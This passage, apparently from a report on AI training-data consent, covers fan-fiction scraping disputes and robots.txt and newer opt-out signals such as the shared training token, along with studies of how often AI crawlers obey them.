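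Many who commented on the statement wanted it to go further. One demanded that training be opt-in, partly because some writers have died and can't opt out. Others were angry that AO3 would continue to accept stories written with AI. Supporters of that policy replied that nobody could reliably identify such stories, so a ban would only encourage people to hide how they had made them. Several commenters wanted the organisation's legal chair, Betsy Rosenblatt, to leave her post. According to one of her defenders, she had said in an interview that AI trained on fan fiction would show a more contemporary and diverse set of ideas than AI trained only on works from before 1927.

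People who comment on a policy statement tend to be those it annoyed, so the thread is a poor guide to what most users thought. But it shows how hard it would be to turn widespread dislike of scraping into terms for AI training. The Organization for Transformative Works would have been the natural "declaring party" for fan fiction under Creative Commons' first scheme, and it had already chosen opt-out, though some of its most committed users wanted opt-in.

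### 12.6 million stories on Hugging Face

In early April 2025 a pseudonymous user, nyuuzyou, scraped AO3 and posted the stories on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets. *Dataset Card for Archive of Our Own (AO3)* lists about 12.6 million works, with the full text of each and its author's username. nyuuzyou went through a range of 63.2 million ID numbers, a figure that also appears in accounts of the case, and about one in five led to a story that anyone could read. In a post announcing the collection, nyuuzyou called it "the most expensive dataset I've created so far".

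PaperDemon, a site for artists and writers, first reported the scraping on 15 April. *Theft of Fanworks Perpetrated by nyuuzyou*, an article on the fan-written wiki Fanlore, lists seven platforms that nyuuzyou scraped, including PaperDemon and AO3. Hundreds of people posted furious reactions on Reddit, according to The Verge's *Fanfiction writers battle AI, one scrape at a time*, and a Tumblr user built a search engine that let writers check whether the dataset included their work.

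The platforms and their users relied on copyright law as well as disapproval. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US website that hosts other people's uploads can avoid liability by removing material when a copyright owner sends a takedown notice. The uploader can send a counter-notice, and the host may then restore the material unless the owner sues.

| Response | Type | What followed |
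|---|---|---|
| Platforms and writers sent takedown notices | Legal notice | The datasets were unavailable on Hugging Face by 23 April |
| nyuuzyou sent a counter-notice | Legal notice | No reply after a week |
| Fans condemned nyuuzyou on Reddit and Hugging Face | Norm | nyuuzyou posted copies elsewhere |
| Writers locked their stories | Technical barrier | It could not affect copies that already existed |

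People often combined these approaches. One fan told nyuuzyou on Hugging Face to "expect to be fighting DMCA takedown notices for the next century", using a legal threat to enforce a norm. Artfol, another of the scraped platforms, gave its users step-by-step instructions for reporting the dataset and a polite template. Some fans went further and proposed reporting the foreign hosts to the Chinese and Russian authorities for carrying LGBTQ content and pornography, even though China already bans the fan fiction site they wanted to protect.

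A Hugging Face user called hikitoxin argued that AO3 had no right to send a notice, since the copyright in each story belongs to its writer. If Hugging Face had accepted this argument, writers would have had to claim their stories one at a time. Hugging Face disabled the whole dataset instead, and the dataset's page now shows only nyuuzyou's description and a reference to the notice.

Copies of the data survived. nyuuzyou uploaded it to ModelScope, a Chinese platform, and to a personal website in Russia. The ModelScope copy was gone within hours, but Fanlore records that the personal site stayed up. Mizrach (2025), in *Ellipsus Digest*, a writing-software company's newsletter, also mentions a copy on a site called DataFish. The Hugging Face page lists 2,244 downloads in a month. Some of these downloads may have been partial or repeated, but nobody can take back the copies that people kept.

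Another dataset avoids the takedown procedure by leaving out the stories. *Archive of Our Own (AO3) Fanfiction Metadata Archive Dataset*, compiled by yrtsk, lists the titles, authors, tags and ID numbers of about 13 million AO3 works, and was still online in April 2026. Its compiler explains how to use an ID number to find the original story, and dismisses copyright complaints in advance as legally unfounded. The dataset's Creative Commons licence requires credit and forbids commercial use, which are two of the fans' own rules.

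The law thus removed the main copy from an American host, but the norm did not persuade nyuuzyou to stop. The norm still mattered, since angry fans spread the news and encouraged one another to send notices. Another Hugging Face user, Kalomaze, thought they had the wrong target and compared the campaign to protesting against the pharmaceutical industry by taking a flamethrower to a local clinic. Kalomaze argued that large AI companies use similar data without disclosing it. Fans could single out nyuuzyou only because nyuuzyou had published the dataset.

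### A million Bluesky posts

Public shaming had worked much faster a few months earlier. On 26 November 2024, Daniel van Strien, a machine learning librarian at Hugging Face, published a dataset of one million public posts from the social network Bluesky. Silicon Republic's *Bluesky dataset for AI training removed from Hugging Face* (2024) reports that he meant it for research and experiments. Hundreds of people replied angrily that he had taken their posts without permission. He removed the dataset and apologized the next day.

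Van Strien had more to lose than nyuuzyou. He used his own name, his employer's reputation was at stake, and he wanted to help people build tools for Bluesky, whose users were complaining. In the inequality g < p × s, p was 1 in both cases because both uploaders announced their datasets. But s, the harm the sanction does to the uploader, was smaller for nyuuzyou, because a pseudonymous uploader who doesn't write fan fiction has little need of fans' approval.

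The protest did not deter others. Yan's *A Spark of the Anti-AI Backlash (on Bluesky)* describes new datasets that appeared within 24 hours, including one of two million posts, as a "somewhat cheeky response". The following week 404 Media reported that another contained almost 300 million. Some of these might have appeared anyway, because Bluesky posts are easy to collect. But if Yan is right about the motive, the protest gave people who enjoyed defying it a new reason to copy, which raised g for them.

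The anger also spread to people who had done nothing. Bluesky users can share lists of accounts to block, and many Hugging Face employees ended up on them. Yan was listed too, and suspects that merely discussing AI was enough. Such a blocklist is a weak deterrent, because someone who expects to be on it either way gains nothing by leaving the posts alone.

### What fans say about AI

Nobody appears to have asked a representative sample of fan writers whether developers may train on their stories. The closest academic survey, *Fanfiction in the Age of AI* (2025), questioned 157 active readers and writers of fan fiction, mainly about stories written with AI. Their views ranged from cautious acceptance of AI as a creative aid to worries about authenticity and about losing the social side of fandom. These answers don't settle whether fan writers consent to training, because someone could use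 AI to plan a story and still object to training on other people's stories.

The journalist Elizabeth Minkel collected comments from fan writers in November 2026, after AO3 had been offline for about two weeks. She closed her online form at 100 responses, totaling 42,000 words. In *The AO3 Outage Exposed Fanfiction's Deep Divisions*, Minkel (2026) explains that she wanted views people would not express on social media, where the most inflammatory posts spread furthest. The respondents were self-selected, and the immediate subject was the outage and its aftermath. Researchers have asked professional artists about consent more directly, but those artists have incomes to protect, so their answers can't substitute for fans' answers.

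Many active fan writers strongly dislike training without consent, but no one knows what share of AO3's users agree, or how many would accept training that came with an opt-out, a promise of credit or a ban on commercial use.

### Are fans being inconsistent?

A defender of AI training can argue that developers treat fan writers much as fan writers treat novelists. Developers and fan writers both take published work without asking, make something new from it and rely on fair use. Many fan writers pay little attention to the original author's wishes, and some write because they were dissatisfied with the original.

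Fans can reply that their rule concerns money and credit. They give their stories away and acknowledge whose characters they use. This is a good answer to people who sell fan fiction. *Vibe Coded AO3 Clone Site Down After Fanfic Authors Buried It* (Cole, 2026) describes sellers on the craft marketplace Etsy who bound free stories into books and charged up to $100 for them.

This answer works less well against nyuuzyou, who gave the dataset away and included the authors' usernames. Fans might say that free data ends up in commercial models and that a finished model's output won't include credits, though whether it could is partly a technical question. Both points are fair, but a university could train a model on the same stories, release it free and publish a list of every author. Fans who would still object are relying on the rule about permission, which they apply to one another but not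 to Disney.

Fans can also defend treating studios differently from fan writers. A studio has lawyers and a large income, which a fan writer lacks, and a fan story rarely replaces a film. The fan writer also shared her work with people she expected to follow the community's customs. Norms often vary with people's position, as when Ellickson's large ranchers excused the owners of small plots from paying for fences. The rule is therefore coherent within the community, but it gives an AI developer much less reason to comply, because a developer who never joined the exchange can ask why fans' wishes should count for more than a novelist's.

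The argument also carries a legal risk for fans. If courts decided that making something new from published work generally requires permission, fan fiction would be legally vulnerable too. Fans therefore need a narrower argument, such as one based on commercial use or the scale of the copying. This may help explain why the Organization for Transformative Works, which exists partly to defend fan works from legal challenge, asked for an opt-out rather than arguing that all training without permission is wrong.

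### Scale and pseudonyms

AO3 went down on 29 October 2026 after what it called a security incident. Readers started sharing folders of stories they had downloaded, and within days there were several unofficial copies of the archive. One was made by Ganesh, who was 17 and living in India, according to the later *An apology from Ganesh*. Ganesh built the site in about 40 hours for less than $200, using AI agents on 40 virtual machines to collect stories from across the web. The copy charged for AI-narrated audiobooks and promised authors 91% of the profit.

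The site had 126,592 visitors in its first 24 hours. It also received more than 2,000 takedown requests, and Ganesh shut it down after selling about 11 audiobooks. The case involved republication rather than training, but it shows how well fans can enforce their norms against someone who cares what they think. Ganesh read the complaints on Reddit and apologized to commenters one by one. Ganesh wrote that the legal demands applied only to individual works, but that receiving them "was a sign that I was doing something wrong". Individual requests alone would have accomplished much less. If each of the 2,000 had covered ten stories, they would have removed 20,000, or about 0.1% of a full copy of AO3.

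Locking did not protect everyone. Cole quotes a writer who found her stories on the clone even though she had locked them all on AO3. Readers' shared folders are one likely source, since a logged-in reader can download a locked story and pass it on. Ganesh also loaded an old dataset and believed that the agents had found others on Hugging Face. The apology doesn't name the datasets, so it is unclear whether nyuuzyou's was among them.

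The site's visitors were less angry than the writers. In a poll on the site, 3,184 people (49%) said it made them happy and 3,057 (47%) said it made them sad. The poll reached only people who had visited the site, many of them to read, but it suggests that a large group of readers either don't know the writers' norms or don't mind breaking them. *The Endless Appetite for Fanfiction* (Minkel, 2024) had already described outsiders profiting from fan fiction and a growing audience with few ties to the people who write it. Stories are now posted on AO3 while fans talk to each other elsewhere, so a new reader can read hundreds of stories without learning the norms.

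Pseudonyms don't necessarily prevent a community from enforcing its norms. A writer who has posted under one name for ten years could lose friends and readers, so other fans can punish them as effectively as if they used their legal name. Fans have little influence over someone whose reputation depends on a different community. In the announcement, nyuuzyou thanked 100 followers on Hugging Face, and people who follow someone for datasets are unlikely to leave because that person released another dataset.

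Pseudonyms also make it harder for writers to complain. The clone site told them to prove authorship by leaving a note on their AO3 profiles, which they could not do while AO3 was down. A formal DMCA notice requires contact details, which a writer of explicit stories may not want to give to a stranger. Even credit can be unwelcome if it draws attention to someone who wanted a small audience. Johnson, who is working on a research dataset of fan fiction with computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, plans to replace titles and pseudonyms with numbers, and to make anyone who wants the test stories confirm that they won't train AI models on them. Using numbers would protect writers' privacy but remove the credit that fans usually insist on.

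## How robots.txt and newer signals express refusal

AO3 asked Common Crawl to stop collecting its pages by adding an entry to robots.txt. The format is more than thirty years old, and its designers were concerned with overloaded servers, not consent. Most newer ways of refusing AI training either use the same file or work in a similar way.

### Where robots.txt came from

In the early 1990s, some crawlers requested pages so quickly that they overloaded small servers. Others set off scripts with side effects, such as casting a vote. In 1994, Martijn Koster, a software engineer who ran a web server in Britain, proposed that each site keep a file at a fixed address listing the areas crawlers should avoid. He worked out the details on a mailing list with people who wrote crawlers, and the document they agreed on stated that nobody enforced it.

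Search engines obeyed anyway, mainly because the arrangement gave them pages to index and gave sites visitors in return. They also lost little by obeying, since much of what sites excluded was duplicate or temporary material they didn't want. Site operators could see in their server logs if a crawler ignored the file, and could then block it or complain to its owner. In the inequality g < p × s, g was small and p was high, at least for crawlers that gave their real names.

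Voluntary restraint is harder to sustain for AI training, because developers may most want the pages that sites most want to protect, and training doesn't send those sites any visitors. A site can see in its server logs that a crawler fetched a page, but not whether the crawler's operator later trained a model on it. Slater and Masiello's main precedent for voluntary restraint therefore comes from a time when restraint required giving up less and breaches were easier to see.

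### How the file works

The IETF published a formal specification, RFC 9309, in September 2022. A robots.txt file contains groups of rules, and each group starts by naming the crawlers it applies to. Suppose an illustrator who runs her own website publishes this file:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: Googlebot
Allow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /sketches/
Allow: /sketches/free/
```

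- The first group names GPTBot, the crawler that OpenAI uses to collect training data. Every address on the site begins with a slash, so "Disallow: /" asks GPTBot to fetch nothing.
- The second group admits Googlebot, Google's search crawler, to the whole site.
- The asterisk in the third group stands for any crawler that the file doesn't name. These crawlers may fetch everything outside the sketches folder.
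- The last line makes an exception for free sketches. An address in that subfolder matches both rules in the group, and the longer rule wins.

A crawler follows the group of rules that names it and ignores the asterisk group, so Googlebot may fetch all the sketches. If a site has no robots.txt file, crawlers may fetch anything, which makes the format opt-out. RFC 9309 states that the rules are not a form of access control, so the illustrator depends on OpenAI to make GPTBot read and obey the file.

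### What the illustrator can't express

A site owner can use robots.txt to ask crawlers not to fetch a page, but not to limit how a fetched page is used. Once Googlebot has a page, Google could put it in a search index, train a model on it or do both, and the original format gives the owner no way to allow one use and refuse the other.

The illustrator also has to know the crawlers' names. Deutscher (2026) explains in *Google, Anthropic and others to support new AI crawling opt-out standard* that a site needs a separate entry for each AI crawler, and some providers have several. OpenAI, for example, has GPTBot for training, OAI-SearchBot for search and ChatGPT-User for pages that users ask about. She could instead block every crawler except those she names, but this would also shut out archives and small search engines she has never heard of.

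A robots.txt file covers a website, not an individual work. If an admirer reposts an artist's drawing on their own site, that site's file applies to the copy. If the artist publishes through a portfolio service, the service normally writes the file.

### Signals about use

In 2023 Google introduced Google-Extended, a name that site operators can use in robots.txt to refuse some AI uses of their pages. It has no crawler of its own, and Googlebot still fetches the pages. A rule against Google-Extended asks Google not to use them to train future Gemini models or to ground answers in Gemini Apps and Vertex AI, its service for businesses. Grounding means fetching web content when answering a question. A site operator can therefore stay in Google's search results while refusing training, but the rule applies only to Google.

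Microsoft instead expanded two existing page tags that year, NoArchive and NoCache, so that they also signaled limits on AI use. Until then, site operators had used them to stop search engines from showing stored copies of pages.

Cloudflare, a company that handles web traffic for a large share of the world's sites, introduced Content Signals in September 2025. The scheme adds a line to robots.txt that sets up to three values:

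```
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-input=no, ai-train=no
```

IETF's draft *AIPREF Content Signals* (2025) describes content signals as a set of preferences about how automated systems may use digital material, particularly for training and search. In this scheme, "ai-input" covers grounding and similar uses. A site operator who leaves out a value neither grants nor refuses permission for that use.

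European publishers often use another signal, the Text and Data Mining Reservation Protocol (TDMRep), which a community group at the World Wide Web Consortium developed. It gives publishers a machine-readable way to reserve their rights, as EU law allows. Setting "tdm-reservation" to 1 reserves the rights, and an optional second field links to a policy with contact details or licence terms. A publisher can therefore refuse mining by default and tell developers where to ask for permission. The publisher can put the reservation in a file on its site, in the information its server sends with each page, or in the page itself. TDMRep also works inside some e-book and PDF files, where the reservation can stay with a copy unless someone removes it.

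A developer that reads only robots.txt will miss a rights reservation inside an e-book. IETF's *AI Preference Vocabulary* (2026) acknowledges that recipients can understand only the methods they have implemented. A common standard would help, and the IETF has been trying to write one.

### The IETF's two drafts

The IETF set up its AI Preferences (AIPREF) group in early 2025, partly in response to work on an EU code of practice for AI developers. The group divided its work between two documents. *AI Preference Vocabulary* (Keller and Thomson, 2025) defines the uses that people may want to allow or refuse, and *AI Preference Attachment* (Illyes and Thomson, 2025) specifies how to connect those preferences to a page or file.

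Under the July 2025 version of the attachment draft, a site that welcomes crawlers but refuses AI training could write:

```
User-Agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
```

The second line permits fetching and the third refuses training, a distinction the 1994 format couldn't express. A server can also send the "Content-Usage" line with an individual page or image. According to the IETF's *AI Preference Attachment* (2025), the line can include a path when it appears in robots.txt, so a site could refuse training on only one folder.

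The group has found it harder to agree on which uses to name. An early version of the vocabulary had five categories: automated processing, AI training, generative AI training, AI use and search. The IETF removed "AI use" from the next version, but the group has argued about that category ever since, under names such as "inference" and "grounding".

According to Cooper's *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (2026), by early November the group was close to settling the definition of training, though members were still discussing some of the wording. It had provisionally agreed on most of a definition of search after a longer and more heated discussion. It had not agreed on how to define the other uses of content by a finished model, a category that Cooper, a former IETF chair who now directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, calls broad and amorphous.

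The last category causes trouble. A search engine may show links below a model's summary of the same pages. A publisher may welcome the links but object to the summary, while the search company may regard both as search. A broad refusal of "AI use" could also cover a browser that translates a page for a reader or describes its pictures to someone who is blind.

The people designing these preferences do not expect developers to follow them in every case. *aipref update*, a blog post about the group's work, says that the preferences, like robots.txt, cannot force crawlers to comply. It adds that a site can't foresee every situation in which someone might use its content, and that an overriding interest may sometimes justify ignoring a preference. This is reasonable for a standard, but it leaves each developer to judge whether its own reasons for ignoring a preference are good enough.

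Progress has been slow. Lumar's *AIPREF Content-Usage* reported in August 2026 that the attachment draft had lapsed. IETF drafts expire after six months unless updated, so the lapse didn't mean the group had rejected the draft. But site operators still had no finished standard when four of the largest AI developers announced their own method.

### The shared training token

On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI said they would honour a single robots.txt entry for refusing generative AI training. Kevin Kelley of Anthropic, who wrote the specification, told the AIPREF mailing list the same afternoon that his company had started work on it. The proposal by Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, puts the name of a use where a robots.txt group would normally name a crawler. The illustrator could add this group to her file:

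```
User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /sketches/free/
```

She would then refuse training on everything except the free sketches, and express a preference in favour of training on those. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, explains that the paths follow the usual RFC 9309 rules, including that the longest match wins. Software that doesn't recognise the token skips the group, as it would skip one addressed to an unfamiliar crawler. Kessler (2026), in *One robots.txt line, four AI companies*, says the double underscore makes it unlikely that a crawler will mistake the token for its own name.

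The draft takes its definition of training from the AIPREF vocabulary, where it means using material to change the learned parameters of a generative AI model. The definition excludes grounding and models that only classify or rank things, so an illustrator could not use the token to refuse to let her pictures train an image-recognition system.

A site that doesn't use the token has expressed no preference about training, even if an asterisk group in its robots.txt asks every crawler to stay away from the whole site. The omission hardly matters as long as crawlers comply, because they never fetch the pages. It matters more if a developer gets the pages from somebody else, because the operator hasn't refused training on those copies, even if she thought she had refused everything.

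Sasson (2026) points out in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that a training crawler can respect the token and still request a page. A site worried about server costs therefore still needs the older rules. The draft also allows private agreements to override the token, according to Phillips (2026) in *One Signal, Three Decisions*, so a newspaper could refuse training in general and license its archive to one developer.

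The companies gave different start dates and attached different consequences to an opt-out:

| Company | Start | What an opt-out covers |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Early 2027 | Training, and grounding in Gemini Apps and Vertex AI unless the site has a separate Google-Extended rule |
| Microsoft | 1 February 2027 | Training; a separate setting covers grounding |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | "Foundational generative AI training"; rules for its individual crawlers stay in force |
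| Anthropic | Work has started, no launch date | Training as the draft defines it |
| Meta | No commitment | Nothing so far |

Under Google's version, a newspaper that refuses training may also disappear from Gemini answers that link to their sources. *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes a post by John Mueller of Google, who wrote that Google will treat the token as a refusal of Google-Extended if the site doesn't mention Google-Extended separately. The newspaper could add a rule allowing Google-Extended, but that name covers training as well as grounding. Sasson found no way in Google's documentation to refuse one and keep the other. The AI summaries in Google Search have a separate opt-out.

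Microsoft separates the two uses. A site can allow grounding, refuse it, or allow it only in Microsoft's own products and not in the grounding service Microsoft sells to other companies. None of these choices affects ordinary Bing results, though refusing grounding may make a site less visible in Copilot, Microsoft's assistant.

Microsoft is also withdrawing the AI meaning of NoArchive and NoCache. Rijo, Sasson and Schwartz (2026), in *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls*, all give 1 March 2027 as the deadline. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*, gives 1 February, but probably confuses the deadline with the day Microsoft starts honouring the new settings.

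Pages that rely on the old tags will default to allowing grounding after the deadline, so a publisher who opted out in 2023 and has not revisited its settings since could lose part of that protection without choosing to. Sites still using the old tags on 15 December 2026 can record a temporary refusal of grounding, which expires on 30 September 2027. Sasson reports that once Microsoft finds a new setting anywhere on a site, it ignores the old tags on every other page, so publishers who convert their pages gradually could lose protection on the pages they have not yet converted.

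Meta says it strongly supports publishers' ability to express preferences, but it hasn't agreed to honour the token. Publishers had recently objected collectively to Meta's new commercial terms, and Meta delayed them by a month, according to *Meta delays rollout of updated commercial terms amid publishers' collective pushback* (Guaglione, 2026). Sasson's site, Technical SEO News, reported that the terms would let Meta crawl and train on the website of any business that used its products. Terms like these could undermine a preference signal even if Meta adopted one, because Kelley's draft lets an agreement override the token.

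### Objections to the token

The companies backed the token's draft before the IETF had reviewed it, which Alex Springer, technical lead at the publishers' standards coalition SPUR, calls "the antithesis" of the standards process. Anyone can submit a draft, and Cooper says people submit more than 1,000 a year. The AIPREF group had already adopted an attachment draft with a similar mechanism but had not discussed Kelley's. If enough sites use the token, it could still become the usual way to refuse training, whatever the group decides.

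The companies present the token as a contribution to the IETF's work. Google says the proposal reflects feedback from publishers, civil society groups and regulators, and that the company will keep refining it through the IETF. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* says the announcement strengthens the company's participation in the standards discussions. Cooper notes that OpenAI had contributed very little to those discussions until then.

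The companies have some historical support, since crawlers followed robots.txt for 28 years before the IETF published a specification. Cooper also expects many existing crawlers to be able to read the token sooner than the group's own method. But the companies chose to start with the preference that the group was already closest to agreeing on.

Springer also objects that the token treats training as permitted unless a site opts out. Strictly, the draft treats silence as the absence of a preference, not as consent, but the difference has little practical effect if a developer believes it may lawfully train on anything nobody has refused. OpenAI published a post called *Fair use benefits everyone* on the same day as its announcement. The companies mainly argue that the token is convenient because one entry replaces a list of crawlers, but this doesn't help creators who have never heard of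 robots.txt.

Paul Bannister, chief strategy officer at the media company Raptive, calls the token "window dressing". He points out that the companies haven't promised to stop buying material from outside scrapers or using Common Crawl. This is a serious gap because developers often get their data from other compilers. Common Crawl keeps copies of the robots.txt files it finds, so a developer could narrow the gap by checking the site's instructions from when Common Crawl copied the page. OpenAI's announcement doesn't promise such a check, and the check wouldn't help with pages copied before the token existed. Bannister still thinks publishers should use the token as one tool among many.

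Other critics think the companies have addressed the wrong use. Cooper argues that the industry's attention has moved from training to what finished models do with content. She also finds it notable that Google and Microsoft, which control almost the entire web search market, did not offer a matching token for search. They could have made it simple for a site to accept search and refuse training. Google answers that site operators can benefit from the definition of training now, while discussions continue on the rest of the vocabulary.

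How much this omission matters depends on how a maker earns a living. An illustrator who fears that clients will use an image model instead of hiring her has good reason to care about training. A food writer who lives on advertising may lose more when a chatbot fetches her latest recipe and gives readers everything they need to cook it. The token lets her ask developers not to train on the recipe, but it does nothing to stop a chatbot from fetching it, except at Google.

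## Do AI developers obey the signals?

The crawlers that large AI developers use to collect training data mostly obey robots.txt, at least when researchers test them. Programs that fetch a page when a chatbot user asks about it obey less often. Some scrapers don't identify themselves, so nobody knows how often they comply.

### Tests of training crawlers

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, built two small websites and used robots.txt to ask AI crawlers to stay away from both. One file disallowed every crawler with an asterisk, and the other disallowed AI crawlers by name. The researchers linked to the sites from their own pages and logged every request from September 2024 to March 2025.

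Of the nine AI crawlers that visited, seven obeyed robots.txt, including the training crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and Common Crawl's crawler. Bytespider, run by TikTok's owner ByteDance, read the file but fetched the pages anyway. The ninth, ChatGPT-User, fetches pages for people using ChatGPT. It visited once without reading the file. The researchers hadn't requested the visit and couldn't explain it.

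These companies gave up almost nothing by obeying, since the two test sites contained little that a developer would miss. Another experiment suggests that bots are less likely to obey when they have more to lose by it. Researchers varied the robots.txt rules on their own institution's websites for 40 days and tracked 130 bots that identified themselves, including many kinds besides AI crawlers. The bots were less likely to comply with stricter rules. In the inequality g < p × s, a stricter rule raises g, because a crawler that obeys it gives up more pages.

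The same researchers found that AI search crawlers rarely checked robots.txt, but OpenAI's search crawler obeyed it on Liu and colleagues' sites. Both results could be right, because one company's crawler can behave very differently from the average.

Obedience also doesn't prove that developers are following a norm. EU law gives some refusals legal force, and a company that expects lawsuits has good reason not to be caught ignoring refusals.

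### When a user asks for the page

Liu and colleagues also asked chatbots to open the forbidden pages. In November 2024, the built-in fetchers of ChatGPT and Meta's assistant read robots.txt and stopped. The researchers also found 23 third-party crawlers behind the 5,000 most popular apps in ChatGPT's store. Only one of these crawlers obeyed robots.txt, and twenty never requested the file. This may be neglect more than defiance, since the developer of a small fetching tool may never have thought about robots.txt.

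Cui, Zha and colleagues, in *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, got a different result for ChatGPT itself. They used robots.txt to block ChatGPT's fetcher, ChatGPT-User, from one folder on their own server, then asked ChatGPT to summarise a page in that folder. The fetcher read robots.txt and fetched the page anyway. In May 2024 they collected prices and rankings from five websites that refused the fetcher, including Amazon and Billboard, and asked ChatGPT about them. It answered between 36% and 60% of the questions correctly, depending on the site. This test is weaker evidence, because prices and chart positions often appear on other sites too.

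ChatGPT did better in a later round of tests, reported in Search Engine World's *Do AI Assistants Actually Respect Your robots.txt?* The testers gave each of twelve assistants two secret addresses, one that robots.txt allowed and one that it disallowed. Each page contained its own reference number, so an assistant that reported the number must have read the page. Only ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity did not fetch the disallowed page. The other nine did, including Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Meta AI. The testers used one site and tried each assistant once, so the ranking could easily change.

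OpenAI's documentation used to list ChatGPT-User among the crawlers that follow robots.txt, but the company removed that wording in December 2025, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*. OpenAI now says that because users start ChatGPT-User's visits, "robots.txt rules may not apply." Perplexity says its own fetcher generally ignores the file for the same reason, Search Engine Journal reports, while Anthropic says all three of its crawlers respect it. In March 2026, Google listed a new fetcher, Google-Agent, in a class that generally ignores robots.txt, according to PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026).

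The companies have a reasonable argument for this exception. Someone who opens a page in an ordinary browser doesn't have to consult robots.txt, and an assistant that opens the page for them does much the same job. Publishers can reply that a reader who gets the answer from a chatbot never sees the site's advertisements.

The comparison with a browser is also weaker if one visit serves many people. TollBit, a company that sells publishers tools for charging AI crawlers, tested for this with a web page that showed a new code every second. Its *State of the Bots* (2025) reports that ChatGPT kept returning the same code for about 30 minutes, even to a different account, and that Claude was still returning an old code after 16 days. The page didn't refuse any crawlers, so neither chatbot's developer broke a rule. But a company that stores a page and reuses it for other customers acts less like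 a browser and more like a search engine.

The exception seems less important to someone who objects only to training, because the page is used to write an answer, not to train the model. But Liu and colleagues point out that a developer that trains on its users' conversations may also train on the text of pages fetched during them.

### Reading TollBit's figures

TollBit publishes the most widely quoted figures on compliance. It has an interest in showing that robots.txt doesn't work, since it sells an alternative, but it also has traffic logs from thousands of publishers. It counts any request for a refused page as a breach, regardless of what the crawler's operator has promised.

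TollBit found that the share of AI crawlers' requests that violated robots.txt rose from 3.3% in the last quarter of 2024 to 13.26% in the second quarter of 2025. Digiday's *AI licensing deals, protection measures aren’t slowing web scraping* gives 30% for the last quarter of 2025, and 42% for ChatGPT-User. However, some press accounts put the overall share for that quarter at only about 13%.

Part of any increase in the share of breaches probably comes from a change in the mix of traffic. Digiday reports that requests from training crawlers fell by around 15% between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, while live fetches rose by around 33%. Suppose that 70 of every 100 requests initially came from training crawlers and 30 from live fetchers, and that 2% of the training requests and 40% of the live fetches went to pages whose publishers had refused them. With the change in traffic, the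 overall share of breaches would rise from 13.4% to about 17.3%, even if both rates stayed the same. More publishers have also added refusals, so some visits that previously broke no rule now count as breaches.

TollBit reported that about 15% of the live fetchers it identified on European sites in the first half of 2026 had reached refused pages. This figure counts fetchers, not requests, so it doesn't mean compliance improved. ChatGPT-User broke the rules on more sites than any other fetcher, partly because more sites refuse it. Only 9% of European sites refuse Anthropic's Claude-User, so it has fewer rules to break. But PPC Land also reports that ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and You.com's crawler each reached refused pages on nearly half of the European sites that named them, a rate that the number of refusals can't explain.

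TollBit's comparison between regions needs more caution. TollBit found that crawlers ignored the typical European site's refusals nearly three times as often as the typical North American site's. Its sample of 3,906 publishers included 456 from Europe, and Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds* quotes a researcher who suspects that the mix of TollBit's customers affected the results. Cloudflare and DataDome, a company that blocks bots, don't see the same gap in their data on scraping.

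All these percentages leave out scrapers that pass for human readers. TollBit says some AI browsers and scraping services are indistinguishable from human visitors in site operators' logs. The totals could therefore be too low, even if TollBit's method of counting breaches makes some named companies look worse than they are.

### How refused work still reaches a model

A developer can obey every robots.txt file it reads and still train on work whose maker has refused consent, most simply by having fetched the work before the maker refused.

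Cui and colleagues tested whether trained models could reproduce text from 91 English-language websites that refused the crawlers of several AI developers. They picked out sentences that a Google search found almost nowhere else, then gave a model one sentence and asked for the next. Of 1,796 sentences that the sites had published before May 2023, Gemini 1.0 Pro produced close matches for 112, Claude 3 Haiku for 95 and GPT-4o-mini for 65.

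These counts may be too high. The researchers told the commercial models which words to include, starting with the words of the real sentence, so a model might sometimes have put them in the right order without having seen the page. They checked for false matches, but they did so on an older open model. Open models gave fewer matches, and Google's Gemma 2 gave 45.

Even a genuine match wouldn't prove that a crawler disobeyed. OpenAI announced GPTBot in August 2023 and Google announced Google-Extended a month later, so the websites couldn't have refused either by name when they published these sentences. The developers may have collected the pages before then, or got them from somebody else.

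An AI developer whose crawler is refused by a site may still be able to get the site's pages from Common Crawl. In April 2024, Cui and colleagues found 1,583 websites, including that of the academic publisher Elsevier, that refused GPTBot completely but gave Common Crawl's crawler full access. OpenAI says that refusing GPTBot indicates that a site's content should not be used for training. Taken literally, this would cover Common Crawl's copies too, but a site's owner can't tell from its logs whether OpenAI applies it that way. Anthropic partly connects the two kinds of refusal, since TollBit reports that Anthropic's crawlers also stay away from sites that refuse Common Crawl.

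Other publishers refuse AI training only in their terms or other written policies, which crawlers don't check. Cui and colleagues examined 98 websites with written policies against AI training and found that 18 of them let every AI crawler in. FineWeb, a widely used open training dataset made from Common Crawl, contains 197,151 pages from sites with such policies.

Developers can also buy web content. Digiday's *New data shows publishers face growing AI bot, third-party scraper activity* describes a report that identified 21 vendors selling publishers' content to more than 70 companies, including Apple, IBM and the AI developer Cohere. The buyers may want the content for live answers, training or something else. TollBit says some scraping services include ways to get past a site's defences. A company that buys from such a vendor can get the content without sending its own crawler, so the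 purchase doesn't affect its record of obeying robots.txt.

Creators find it even harder to keep a work from AI developers when there are copies on several sites. Suppose a short story is on five websites, perhaps only one of which the author controls. If each site independently has an 80% chance of keeping the story from a particular developer, the chance that all five succeed is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

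### Blocking crawlers

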